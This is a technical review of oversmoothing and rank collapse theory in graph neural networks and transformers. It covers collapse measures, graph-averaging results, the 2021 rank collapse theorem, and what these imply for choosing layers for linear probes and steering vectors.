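# What oversmoothing and rank collapse theory says about information flow in deep transformers

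## What is measured: token similarity, rank and concept information

Oversmoothing is the tendency of the vectors inside a deep neural network to become more alike from layer to layer. Rank collapse is a closely related effect in which all the vectors in a layer come to lie along a single direction. Both are relevant to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, because their central operation, attention, computes weighted averages of vectors, and repeated averaging shrinks the differences between them. Researchers first described the effect in graph neural networks, and a 2021 theorem extended it to attention. If the differences between vectors disappear with depth, so does any information carried only by those differences. This would matter to anyone who reads concepts from a language model's internal vectors, or alters the vectors to change the model's output,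 since both techniques work well at some layers and badly at others.

### How a decoder transformer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. A prompt of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns. Most current language models are decoder transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. They pass $X$ through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feedforward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for each part.

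An attention block contains several heads that work side by side. Each head computes an $n \times n$ matrix of weights,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q (X W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The softmax exponentiates every entry and divides it by the total of its row, so no weight is negative and every row sums to one. In a decoder the weights on later tokens are zero. The head's output for token $i$ is then

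$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O,$$

a weighted average of token vectors, which the learned matrix $W_V W_O$ stretches or turns in the same way for every token.

Suppose, for example, that three tokens hold the values 0, 3 and 9 in some coordinate, and that each token gives half its weight to itself and a quarter to each of the others (ignoring the rule about later tokens). One round of averaging turns the values into 3, 3.75 and 5.25, which shrinks their range from 9 to 2.25. A second round shrinks it to about 0.56. An average can't fall outside the range of its inputs, so only the matrix $W_V W_O$, or some other part of the network, can spread the values out again.

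The feedforward block applies one learned nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the division of labour: attention moves information between token positions, while the feedforward blocks do most of the work of extracting features. Neither block overwrites its input. Each adds its output to it:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(X)_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

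A residual connection, or skip connection, carries $x_i$ unchanged past a block. The residual stream is the running vector to which every block adds its output. With residual connections, a layer adds an average to each token's vector instead of replacing the vector with that average.

Layer normalisation keeps the values in each token's vector in a workable range by subtracting the mean of the vector's coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, use a variant that skips the subtraction. Early transformers normalised the stream after adding each block's output, which is called Post-Norm. Most modern ones use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the copy of the stream that enters each block, so the stream itself can grow. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next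 token.

### Probes and steering vectors

Concept information is whatever in a layer's vectors distinguishes prompts or tokens that have some property from those that lack it. The standard instrument for finding it is the linear probe. A researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records the vectors at one layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ so that the score $w^\top x$ is high for examples with the property and low for the rest. When the label belongs to a whole prompt, the probe also needs a rule for turning many token vectors into one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio, gives the simplest rule, the mean over tokens:

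$$f(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j .$$

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares this mean with three alternatives: the maximum, the last token, and a softmax-weighted sum. Each probe uses only one layer, so researchers have to choose which one. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) trains a separate probe at every layer, including the initial embeddings, and looks for the peak of the resulting curve across layers. The study collects 617 such curves across models, datasets, pooling rules and probe types.

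Steering goes the other way and writes into the residual stream. The usual recipe, as Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, describe it, starts from $N$ pairs of prompts that differ in the target behaviour. The steering vector at layer $l$ is the average difference between their stream vectors, which is the same as the difference between two means,

$$v_l = m_l^{+} - m_l^{-},$$

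where $m_l^{+}$ is the mean vector of the $N$ prompts with the behaviour and $m_l^{-}$ that of their $N$ counterparts. During generation the researcher adds $\alpha v_l$ to the stream at that layer, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Here the choice of layer can decide the outcome. When Nguyen and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientiousness, early layers left its answers close to the unsteered baseline, layer 15 improved them, and some other layers made them worse than no steering at all. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) adds that the right layer is rarely known in advance, so a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even where a strong intervention exists. In practice researchers often fall back on a rule of thumb. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, steers at layer 40 because it sits in the middle of the range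 where a probe was accurate and leaves half the network still to act on the change. A theory that predicted good layers from the geometry of the vectors would replace a good deal of trial and error.

### Four measures of collapse

The most direct measure splits the matrix of token vectors in two. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, write

$$X = \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top + R,$$

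where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The vector $\bar{x}$ is the common part, which all tokens share, and $R$ is the between-token part, whatever remains of each token after subtraction. (Dong and colleagues call $R$ "the residual", though it has nothing to do with the residual connection.) They choose $\bar{x}$ to make the remainder as small as possible, and under the ordinary sum-of-squares norm this gives the mean of the token vectors. The norm $\|R\|$ is zero exactly when all tokens are identical. It also doubles when every vector doubles, so Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, use the ratio $\|R\| / \|\mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top\|$ instead, which they take from signal processing.

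Mean cosine similarity ignores length altogether and compares directions:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

It equals 1 when all tokens point the same way. Tokens with related meanings should have similar vectors, so a high value is not necessarily a problem. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (2026) therefore treats only values higher than meaning can explain as a possible sign of collapse.

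Effective rank counts directions. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the strength of the matrix along each of its principal directions. With real data tiny values never vanish exactly, so the count depends on an arbitrary threshold. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), removed the threshold by treating the singular values as a probability distribution and taking the exponential of its entropy:

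$$\mathrm{erank}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_m \sigma_m}.$$

The result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and rescaling the whole matrix does not affect it. It equals 1 only when all the rows of the matrix lie along a single direction.

Matrix entropy, the measure that Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, favour, works on the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which are the squares of the singular values. In its most common form it is

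$$S_1(X) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}.$$

Squaring the singular values gives the dominant directions more weight, so $\exp(S_1)$ never exceeds the effective rank. For example, singular values of 2 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.89 and an $\exp(S_1)$ of 1.65. Skean and colleagues reverse this inequality. Their proof rescales the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set sums to one, but still treats the eigenvalues as the squares of the singular values. The error does not affect their measurements, but readers cannot use effective rank as a lower bound on matrix entropy.

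These measures can give conflicting results even for a matrix of three tokens with two coordinates each, such as $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The first row of the table gives the measures' values for this matrix, and the rows below give their values for two variations.

| Tokens | Norm of between-token part | Ratio to common part | Mean cosine | Effective rank | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
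| (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 1.63 | 2.83 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, 10), (1, 10), (−1, 10) | 1.63 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.34 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The original three tokens lie on one line, so effective rank and matrix entropy take the same values as in total collapse. Yet one token points the opposite way from the other two, and the between-token part is almost three times as large as the common part. Removing one of the duplicates lowers the cosine to −1, its minimum, while the rank stays at one.

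Adding 10 to every token's second coordinate doesn't change the differences between tokens. However, the mean cosine rises to 0.99, which is close to complete collapse, while effective rank rises from 1 to 1.34, which suggests less collapse. A probe on the first coordinate identifies the odd token as easily as before. In the last row of the table, the tokens have the same direction but different lengths, so cosine and rank both indicate collapse even though no two tokens are equal.

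In the limit of infinite depth, tokens that converge to one vector (as measured by the ratio) also converge in angle, and tokens that converge in angle also converge to rank one. The reverse does not always hold. Dovonon and colleagues prove that a simplified layer with a residual connection, repeated indefinitely, can reach rank one without its tokens becoming identical or aligned. *KiteNorm* (2026), a study of Post-Norm transformers, reports that the measures behave similarly in practice and so uses only cosine similarity. That may be reasonable for the networks it examines, but the measures are not interchangeable in general, especially when a large shared component, like the 10 in the table, dominates the vectors.

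### Differences within a prompt and differences between prompts

All the collapse theorems concern the rows of one matrix $X$, which represent the tokens of a single prompt. Probes often depend on differences between prompts instead. For example, a probe for "this prompt is in French" can succeed even if every token within each prompt has the same vector. Suppose all tokens of a French prompt equal $(1,0)$ and all tokens of an English prompt equal $(0,1)$. Each prompt has collapsed completely by every measure above, yet the weights $w = (1,-1)$ separate the two languages without error. By contrast, a probe for "this token names a city" must give *Paris* a higher score than the other words of the same sentence. This is impossible after a complete collapse, because no function, linear or otherwise, can give different scores to identical vectors. At most, the probe could detect that the prompt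 mentions a city somewhere.

A linear probe that averages over tokens computes $w^\top \bar{x}$, so its score depends only on the common part. Steering that adds the same vector at every token position, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* does, shifts the common part and leaves the between-token part $R$ unchanged at the layer of the intervention. Losing the between-token part entirely would therefore not, by itself, stop either method from working on a property of the whole prompt.

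The literature is easy to misread because the same names are used for measures over the tokens of one prompt and measures over many data points. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), for example, computes effective rank over a matrix whose rows are many data points, not the tokens of one prompt. Skean and colleagues use separate names. Prompt entropy is matrix entropy over the tokens of one prompt, and dataset entropy is matrix entropy over the mean vectors of many prompts. They also argue that the two are linked. Under idealised assumptions, including Gaussian input data, they derive that dataset entropy grows more slowly when prompt entropy is at its minimum than at its maximum, and they infer that compressing tokens too far can limit how well prompts separate. However, the derivation leaves out a step in their own definition of entropy, which is division by the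 sum of the eigenvalues. In both of their cases the prompts' mean vectors are random points on a sphere, and only the radius differs. Dividing by the sum cancels the radius and gives both cases the same entropy, so the argument does not establish the link.

None of this guarantees that the common part holds the concept a researcher wants. If only one word in a thousand tokens indicates the concept and the weights are equal, averaging cuts that word's share to a thousandth, and other variation may obscure it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) rules out the extreme case, in which different prompts produce identical vectors. It proves that in a decoder transformer with random initial weights, after any finite number of ordinary training steps, two different prompts have different last-token vectors with probability one. Billions of comparisons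 across six models found no identical vectors, and in GPT-2 Small the distances between prompts grew with depth. But a probe needs much more than distinct vectors. A probe for French needs one direction that separates French prompts from the rest, and the theorem allows vectors that differ only slightly and in no consistent direction.

Collapse theory suggests that intermediate layers may be best for probing and steering, with the best layer coming earlier for properties of single tokens than for properties of whole prompts. At the first layer, the last token's vector contains information only about that token, so attention still has to bring in information about the rest of the prompt. Many layers later, averaging may have erased the differences between tokens. This guess still has to be checked against the theorems and measurements. The effect of residual connections also has to be established,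 because they keep each token's original vector in the running sum and the averaging argument ignores them.

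## Repeated averaging in graph neural networks

Graph neural networks process data in which some items are linked to others. The items are called nodes, the links are called edges, and each node has a vector of features. A typical task is to classify the nodes when only a few have labels. In the Cora dataset, for example, the nodes are 2,708 documents, the edges are citations, and the classes are subject areas. Each layer averages features over a node's neighbours, much as attention averages over tokens.

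### Graph convolution as an average

The best-known design, the graph convolutional network, updates the matrix $X$ of node vectors by

$$X^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(P X^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $P$ does the averaging. In the simplest version, each node's new vector is the mean of its own and its neighbours' vectors. The standard version gives a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/\sqrt{(1+d_i)(1+d_j)}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. The weights for a given node need not add up to one.

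Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, argued that this smoothing is the main reason the networks work. On Cora, with 20 labelled documents per class, an ordinary one-layer network that ignored the citations classified 53% of documents correctly. Adding the averaging step raised this to 71%. With two layers, it raised accuracy from 56% to 80%. Linked documents usually share a subject, so averaging makes documents on one subject more alike and easier to separate from the rest.

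Extra rounds of averaging can make groups harder to tell apart. Li and his co-authors also ran untrained graph neural networks on a social network of the 34 members of a karate club, who fall into two groups. The groups were poorly separated after one layer, fairly distinct after two, and mixed together after three or more.

This follows from the eigenvalues of $P$. In a connected graph where every node also counts as its own neighbour, plain averaging leaves only one pattern unchanged, the one in which all nodes have the same value. The other eigenvectors have eigenvalues strictly between −1 and 1, and $l$ rounds multiply each eigenvector by its eigenvalue to the power $l$, so they shrink towards zero. The averaging matrix in the previous section's three-token example has eigenvalues 1, ¼ and ¼, which is why each round cut the range of values to a quarter. Li and colleagues prove that all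 nodes in a connected part of the graph converge to one value. Under the standard weights, they instead converge to values proportional to the square root of their number of links.

### How fast the differences shrink

That theorem covers averaging alone. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, added the learned matrices and ReLU. Let $\lambda$ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of $P$ apart from 1, and $s$ the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Let $d(X)$ be the distance from $X$ to the nearest matrix in which a node's vector depends only on its number of links and on which connected part of the graph it belongs to. Then

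$$d\big(X^{(l)}\big) \le (s\lambda)^l\, d\big(X^{(0)}\big).$$

If $s\lambda < 1$, everything else about the nodes disappears exponentially fast. ReLU can't prevent this, because it never increases the distance.

The condition is much narrower than the paper's title suggests, and training tends not to produce networks that meet it. If $s$ is below 1, the whole matrix shrinks to zero, so the informative cases have $s$ between 1 and $1/\lambda$. On Cora that range runs from 1 to about 1.0036. To test the theory, Oono and Suzuki had to add random citations, which raised the upper limit to 1.11. Even then, networks with weights above that limit almost always did better than those below it, and a three-layer network's weights did not fall below it during training.

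Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, gave a simpler proof based on Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences across all edges:

$$E(X) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\text{edges}} \left\| \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{1+d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{1+d_j}} \right\|^2 .$$

Averaging multiplies the energy by at most $\lambda^2$, the weight matrix by at most $s^2$, and ReLU by at most 1, so

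$$E\big(X^{(l+1)}\big) \le s^2\lambda^2\, E\big(X^{(l)}\big).$$

Cai and Wang compute the averaging factor from the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $I - P$, but their proof requires the non-zero eigenvalue farthest from 1, so $\lambda$ is based on that eigenvalue here. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $s = 1$, at most 1.5% of the energy remains after 20 layers. With $s = 1.2$, the factor per layer is 1.17, and the bound no longer guarantees any loss.

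Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, turned such results into a definition. A valid measure $\mu$ must be zero exactly when all nodes have the same vector, and must satisfy the triangle inequality. Oversmoothing then means exponential decay with depth,

$$\mu\big(X^{(l)}\big) \le C_1 e^{-C_2 l},$$

for some positive constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The constants have to hold at every depth, since any single network of fixed depth satisfies the inequality for some choice of them. The survey's preferred measure is the square root of a Dirichlet energy without the degree corrections,

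$$E(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2 .$$

If every node is linked to every other, this energy equals $2\|R\|^2$, where $R$ is the between-token part defined in the previous section. The graph and transformer measures therefore agree in the case closest to unmasked attention.

### Noise removal and mixing

None of these bounds explains why two rounds of averaging helped in the karate club and on Cora. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates two effects of averaging. Averaging removes noise by making nodes of the same class more alike, and it mixes the classes by making nodes of different classes more alike.

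Their model is a random graph with $N$ nodes in two equal classes. Two nodes of the same class have a link with probability $p$, and two nodes of different classes with a smaller probability $q$. Each node starts with one number, which is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A layer replaces this number with the mean over the node's neighbours, and the model has no nonlinearity. If the class means start a distance $g_0$ apart, the gap between them after $n$ rounds is approximately

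$$g_n = g_0 \left(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\right)^{n}.$$

The classifier compares a single node's number with the midpoint of the two class means. It makes fewer errors when the gap between the means is large relative to the noise.

Suppose each node has 20 neighbours, 18 from its own class and two from the other, and that the class means are 0 and 1. After one round of averaging, the mean of the first class is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ and that of the second is 0.9, so the gap shrinks to 0.8. The noise shrinks much more, because the average of 20 independent errors has a standard deviation $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ times the original. The signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of $0.8/0.22 \approx 3.6$. If the standard deviation of the noise initially equalled the gap, the error rate falls from 31% to under 4%.

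A second round helps again as long as the neighbourhoods of different nodes hardly overlap. Each node then draws on nearly 400 starting values. The noise falls to about 0.07 times its starting value and the gap to 0.64 times its own, so the ratio is about nine times what it was at the start. But in a finite graph, later rounds eventually have no new nodes to draw on. Wu and colleagues prove that the noise can never fall below $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.032 times its starting value in a graph of 1,000 nodes. The gap keeps shrinking, and after ten rounds it is 0.107 times its starting value. The ratio is then at most 3.4 times its starting value, less than after a single round. After 20 rounds it is below 0.37 times its starting value, and the classifier would do better with no averaging.

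The best depth is therefore somewhere in between, and usually small. In the model, it grows no faster than $\log N/\log\log N$, up to a constant factor, because a few steps reach almost every node in such graphs.

Later rounds do harm here because the finite graph limits how far the noise can fall, while links between classes keep shrinking the gap between them. The harm also depends on the classifier's threshold, which the model fixes in advance. After many rounds, all nodes hold nearly the same number, an average over the whole graph, and most of the remaining noise is the random error in that average. All nodes share this error, so a classifier that chose a new threshold for each graph could cancel it. When the classes are tightly linked internally, the difference between them also fades more slowly than any other difference, so the small differences that remain still follow the classes.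 A linear probe for a property of single tokens usually has one threshold for all prompts, much like the classifier in the model.

In simulations with 2,000 nodes, the best depth was close to the one the theory predicted, and it was greater when nodes had more links within their own class. Accuracy still fell with depth even though the final classifier could learn its own threshold. Gradient descent has trouble fitting very small differences, which may explain part of that drop. On Cora and two other citation graphs, the distances between class means and the spread within classes both shrank with depth, but the spread stopped shrinking after a few layers.

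Wu and colleagues also examine what happens if every layer adds back a share $\alpha$ of the node's starting vector:

$$x^{(n+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P x^{(n)} + \alpha\, x^{(0)} .$$

They call this an initial residual connection. In a transformer, a residual connection carries forward the previous vector, not the first one. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the links of the worked example, the class gap levels off at 0.36 instead of vanishing. But each node also keeps a tenth of its original noise, so in a very deep network the ratio of gap to noise is at most about 3.6 times its starting value, roughly what one round of plain averaging achieves. On large graphs, or graphs with strongly separated classes, the best network with this connection did worse than the best one without it.

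Oono and Suzuki give a reason to doubt that ordinary residual connections help. Adding a node's current vector to the average multiplies the common value by 2 and a pattern with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $1+\mu$, so the pattern still shrinks relative to the common value, keeping $(1+\mu)/2$ of its relative size each round. For an eigenvalue of ¼, it keeps 0.625 instead of the 0.25 it would keep without the residual connection. Yet they also point to a 56-layer graph network with residual connections that performed well, and conclude that the matter may be more complicated. *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (2026) cites a later proof by Scholkemper and colleagues that residual connections and normalisation can prevent oversmoothing under certain conditions.

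### Does oversmoothing make deep graph networks fail?

Deep graph networks often perform badly, but averaging may not be the cause. Wu and colleagues compared networks with a learned matrix in every layer against networks that only averaged and then trained a final classifier. In their linear model, the extra matrices add no power and do no harm. On the three citation graphs, the two kinds performed about equally at shallow depths, but beyond ten layers the networks with learned matrices did much worse. Both kinds average equally often at the same depth, so much of the drop in performance came from the difficulty of training.

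*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that averaging contributes very little to the measured decay. In tests on 128-layer networks, standard measures of oversmoothing fell about as fast with averaging removed, leaving the weight matrices and ReLU, as they did in the full network. With only averaging left, they fell far more slowly. In the full networks, all values had collapsed to zero within a few layers. The usual random starting weights in graph software are too small for ReLU, which roughly halves the mean square of the values at each layer. Dirichlet energy falls whenever the vectors shrink, even when the nodes are no more alike in relative terms, so shrinkage can be mistaken for oversmoothing. Cai and Wang had already warned in a footnote that "over-smoothing" was a misnomer for this reason.

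Park and colleagues then trained graph convolutional networks with residual connections and batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from a batch of data. Accuracy stayed stable in networks of up to 1,024 layers. Deep graph networks can therefore remain accurate, although shallow networks still performed best on many of the eight datasets.

In a further experiment, every node started with the same vector. Trained graph convolutional networks still reached at least 91% of their normal accuracy on all five datasets, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that such networks can escape oversmoothing. But the weights in these networks depend on how many links each node has, so identical vectors become different after one layer. The network rebuilds differences from the graph, which it receives at every layer, and does not recover the lost features. Graph attention networks,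 whose weights always sum to one, failed this test.

Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, also reject Dirichlet energy as a measure but keep the idea of collapse. They object that most studies track the energy through the layers of one very deep, untrained network. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) still does this, with 100 untrained layers. Zhang and colleagues instead trained separate networks with between two and 24 layers on seven datasets and compared accuracy with the logarithm of each measure at the last hidden layer. A measure that tracks harmful collapse should fall as accuracy falls, so the two should correlate positively.

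| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.91 |
| Numerical rank | 0.84 |
| Dirichlet energy divided by squared norm | 0.40 |
| Mean cosine distance between neighbours | 0.16 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 |

Numerical rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The negative sign in the last row means that networks with more Dirichlet energy tended to be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in a linear network with random weights, the differences between nodes shrink relative to the common part whatever the size of the weights, so the numerical rank approaches one. Averaging therefore does cause collapse in that setting, when collapse is measured independently of overall scale.

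The correlations are weaker evidence about cause, because rank and accuracy both fell as the networks got deeper, and a network that has failed to train may have low-rank vectors for that reason alone. Kelesis (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing*, reports that reducing oversmoothing lets deep networks beat shallow ones on some tasks. This supports a causal role for oversmoothing, but the paper analyzes the size of the node vectors and the singular values of the weights, which also affect how easily a network trains.

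Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, Bison and Sperduti (2025) show that Cai and Wang's energy fails the survey's definition, because it stays positive for identical vectors whenever linked nodes have different numbers of links. They recommend matching the measure to the averaging matrix. Even when a suitable measure shows no collapse, a network may still perform badly. Rusch and colleagues kept the energy of a deep network nearly constant by adding a learned constant vector at each layer, but the network performed as badly as before.

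Repeated averaging with fixed weights erases relative differences, but the evidence does not show that this is the main reason deep graph networks fail. Poor scaling and training difficulties explain much of that failure, and standard remedies largely remove it.

### From fixed graphs to attention

Attention weights always sum to one, unlike the standard graph weights, so once all token vectors are identical, neither attention nor the feedforward block can separate them. Transformers therefore cannot leave this state in the way Park and colleagues found that graph convolutional networks can.

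The rates of decay are harder to carry over to transformers. They depend on $\lambda$, which exists because the graph's averaging matrix is the same at every layer. Attention computes new weights from the input in every head and layer, and in a decoder the links also run in only one direction. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proved that graph attention networks still oversmooth, though some researchers had hoped learned weights would prevent it. The proof assumes that the product of the weight matrices, with entries replaced by their absolute values, stays bounded. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, attributes the result partly to softmax, which never gives any neighbour a weight of exactly zero. But a weight can be very close to zero, which can make the mixing extremely slow. In the worked example, a head that gave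 99% of its weight to tokens of the same class would keep 98% of the class gap per round instead of 80%, and could still average away noise.

The trade-off also depends on the concept. For a property of single tokens, such as naming a city, attention mixes tokens that have the property with tokens that lack it, as in the two-class graph. For a property of the whole prompt, such as being in French, all the tokens a head can average belong to the same class. Averaging then removes noise without narrowing the gap between French and English prompts, so this model doesn't predict a fall in accuracy in later layers. Probe accuracy often peaks in middle layers, much like the rise and fall in the graph model, but mixing between classes can't explain such a peak for properties of whole prompts.

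## Attention without residual connections: the 2021 rank collapse theorem

Averaging over a fixed graph shrinks the differences between nodes by a roughly constant factor at every layer. Attention can shrink the differences between tokens much faster, because it computes its weights from the token vectors. As tokens become more alike, their attention weights also become more similar, so the next average shrinks the remaining differences by a larger factor. Dong and colleagues proved that in networks made only of attention layers, with no residual connections or feedforward blocks, these differences shrink to zero doubly exponentially with depth if the weight matrices and the starting differences are small enough.

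### Why similar tokens receive nearly the same average

Take a single head, and write $B = W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$, so that its attention scores are $X B X^\top$. Substituting $X = \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top + R$ splits the scores into four terms. Two of these add the same number to every entry of a row, which doesn't change the softmax of that row. The other two remain:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{1}r^\top + E\big), \qquad r = R B^\top \bar{x}, \qquad E = R B R^\top .$$

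The vector $r$ gives each token a score that doesn't depend on which token is attending to it. Two tokens can attend differently only because of $E$. It contains $R$ twice, so halving the differences between tokens cuts $E$ to a quarter. If $E$ were zero, every row of $A$ would equal $q = \mathrm{softmax}(r)$, so all tokens would receive the same average and the collapse would be complete after one layer.

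The head's output, with $W = W_V W_O$, is

$$A X W = \mathbf{1}\,\big(\bar{x} + R^\top q\big)^\top W \;+\; \big(A - \mathbf{1}q^\top\big) R\, W .$$

Everything before the plus sign is the same for all tokens, so any difference between them comes from $(A - \mathbf{1}q^\top) R\, W$. When $E$ is small, $A - \mathbf{1}q^\top$ is roughly proportional to $E$, and therefore to the square of $R$. Multiplying by $R$ makes the new between-token part proportional to the cube of the old one.

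An example with two tokens, each with a single coordinate, is enough to show this. Their values are $a$ and $-a$, and every weight in the head is 1. The first token's scores are $a^2$ for itself and $-a^2$ for the other token, so its output is $a\tanh(a^2)$, and the second token's output is $-a\tanh(a^2)$. For small $a$, $\tanh(a^2) \approx a^2$, so the outputs are close to $a^3$ and $-a^3$. With $a = 0.5$, each token gives 62% of its attention to itself and 38% to the other in the first layer, and 50.7% and 49.3% in the second.

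The weights in this example approach equality, but in general the rows of $A$ only become similar to one another. If the common part stays the same size while $R$ shrinks, $r$ shrinks too and every weight approaches $1/n$, but a large common part can keep $r$ large for a while. If we add 10 to both tokens in the example, they become 10.5 and 9.5, and each puts more than 99.99% of its weight on the first token. Both outputs are then 10.5 to three decimal places, so the tokens have collapsed even though the weights are very unequal.

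### The cubic bound and when it is empty

Dong and colleagues measure the size of $R$ by adding up absolute values along each row and each column, and taking the geometric mean of the largest row sum and the largest column sum. In this measure, one layer with $H$ heads satisfies

$$\|R'\| \le C\,\|R\|^3, \qquad C = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $\beta$ is an upper limit, for every head, on the size of $W_Q W_K^\top$ times the size of $W$. Applying the bound $L$ times gives

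$$\|R_L\| \le C^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\,\|R_0\|^{3^L} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}\Big(\sqrt{C}\,\|R_0\|\Big)^{3^L}.$$

The exponent $3^L$ itself grows exponentially with depth, hence the name "doubly exponential". The table compares the bound for $C = 1$ with the two-token example and with an average that halves the differences at each layer.

| Layers | Cubic bound, C = 1 | Two-token example | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
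| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.0000000075 | 0.0000000062 | 0.0625 |

The bound falls only if $\sqrt{C}\,\|R_0\| < 1$. With $C = 1$ and a starting difference of 2, it rises to 8, then 512, then about 134 million, so it does not guarantee collapse. The tokens may not collapse in such cases. If the two tokens in the example start at 3 and −3, each attends almost entirely to itself, and one layer reduces their difference by about three parts in a hundred million.

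The guarantee is also pessimistic. For the two-token head, the theorem's constant is eight times larger than the true one, so from a start of 0.5 it guarantees no reduction, although the tokens collapse within three layers. Real networks are much further outside its range. If the between-token part of 128 tokens with 768 coordinates has entries with an average size of 0.8, roughly what layer normalisation produces, its norm is about 250, and the guarantee applies only if $C$ is below 0.00002. In BERT-base, a widely used text model with 12 heads of width 64, getting $C$ below even 1 would require $\beta$ to be below one sixth. Dong and colleagues observed collapse well beyond the range that the theorem covers, so for real networks the evidence is experimental.

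Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, fill some gaps in the proof and find that it also requires the entries of $E$ within any row to differ by less than about 1.256. Under this condition, no token can give another more than about 3.5 times the shared weight in $q$. The proof therefore doesn't cover heads in which different tokens attend sharply to different places. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) restates the theorem with an extra factor in the constant $C$ that depends on the attention weights, but the cubic rate stays the same.

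The theorem also assumes that every token can attend to every other, as in BERT. In a decoder, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the rows of $A$ differ even when $E$ is zero. The cubic argument therefore doesn't apply directly to decoders, which are the models that researchers usually probe and steer.

Masumura and Taki measured the collapse directly in untrained attention-only networks with the dimensions of a small image transformer. The ratio of the between-token part to the whole matrix was 0.49 after one layer, 0.077 after two, 0.0008 after three and 0.0000018 after four. The second layer reduced the ratio about sixfold, the third about 95-fold and the fourth more than 450-fold, whereas under ordinary exponential decay each layer would reduce it by the same factor. The ratio then stayed flat up to 12 layers, probably because it had reached the rounding error of the arithmetic.

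### What survives the collapse

Each row of $A$ sums to one, so an average of $n$ copies of $\bar{x}$ is still $\bar{x}$. Averaging therefore leaves the common part alone, and only the head's matrix $W$ changes it. When $E$ is small, the new common part is approximately

$$\bar{x}' = W^\top\big(\bar{x} + R^\top q\big).$$

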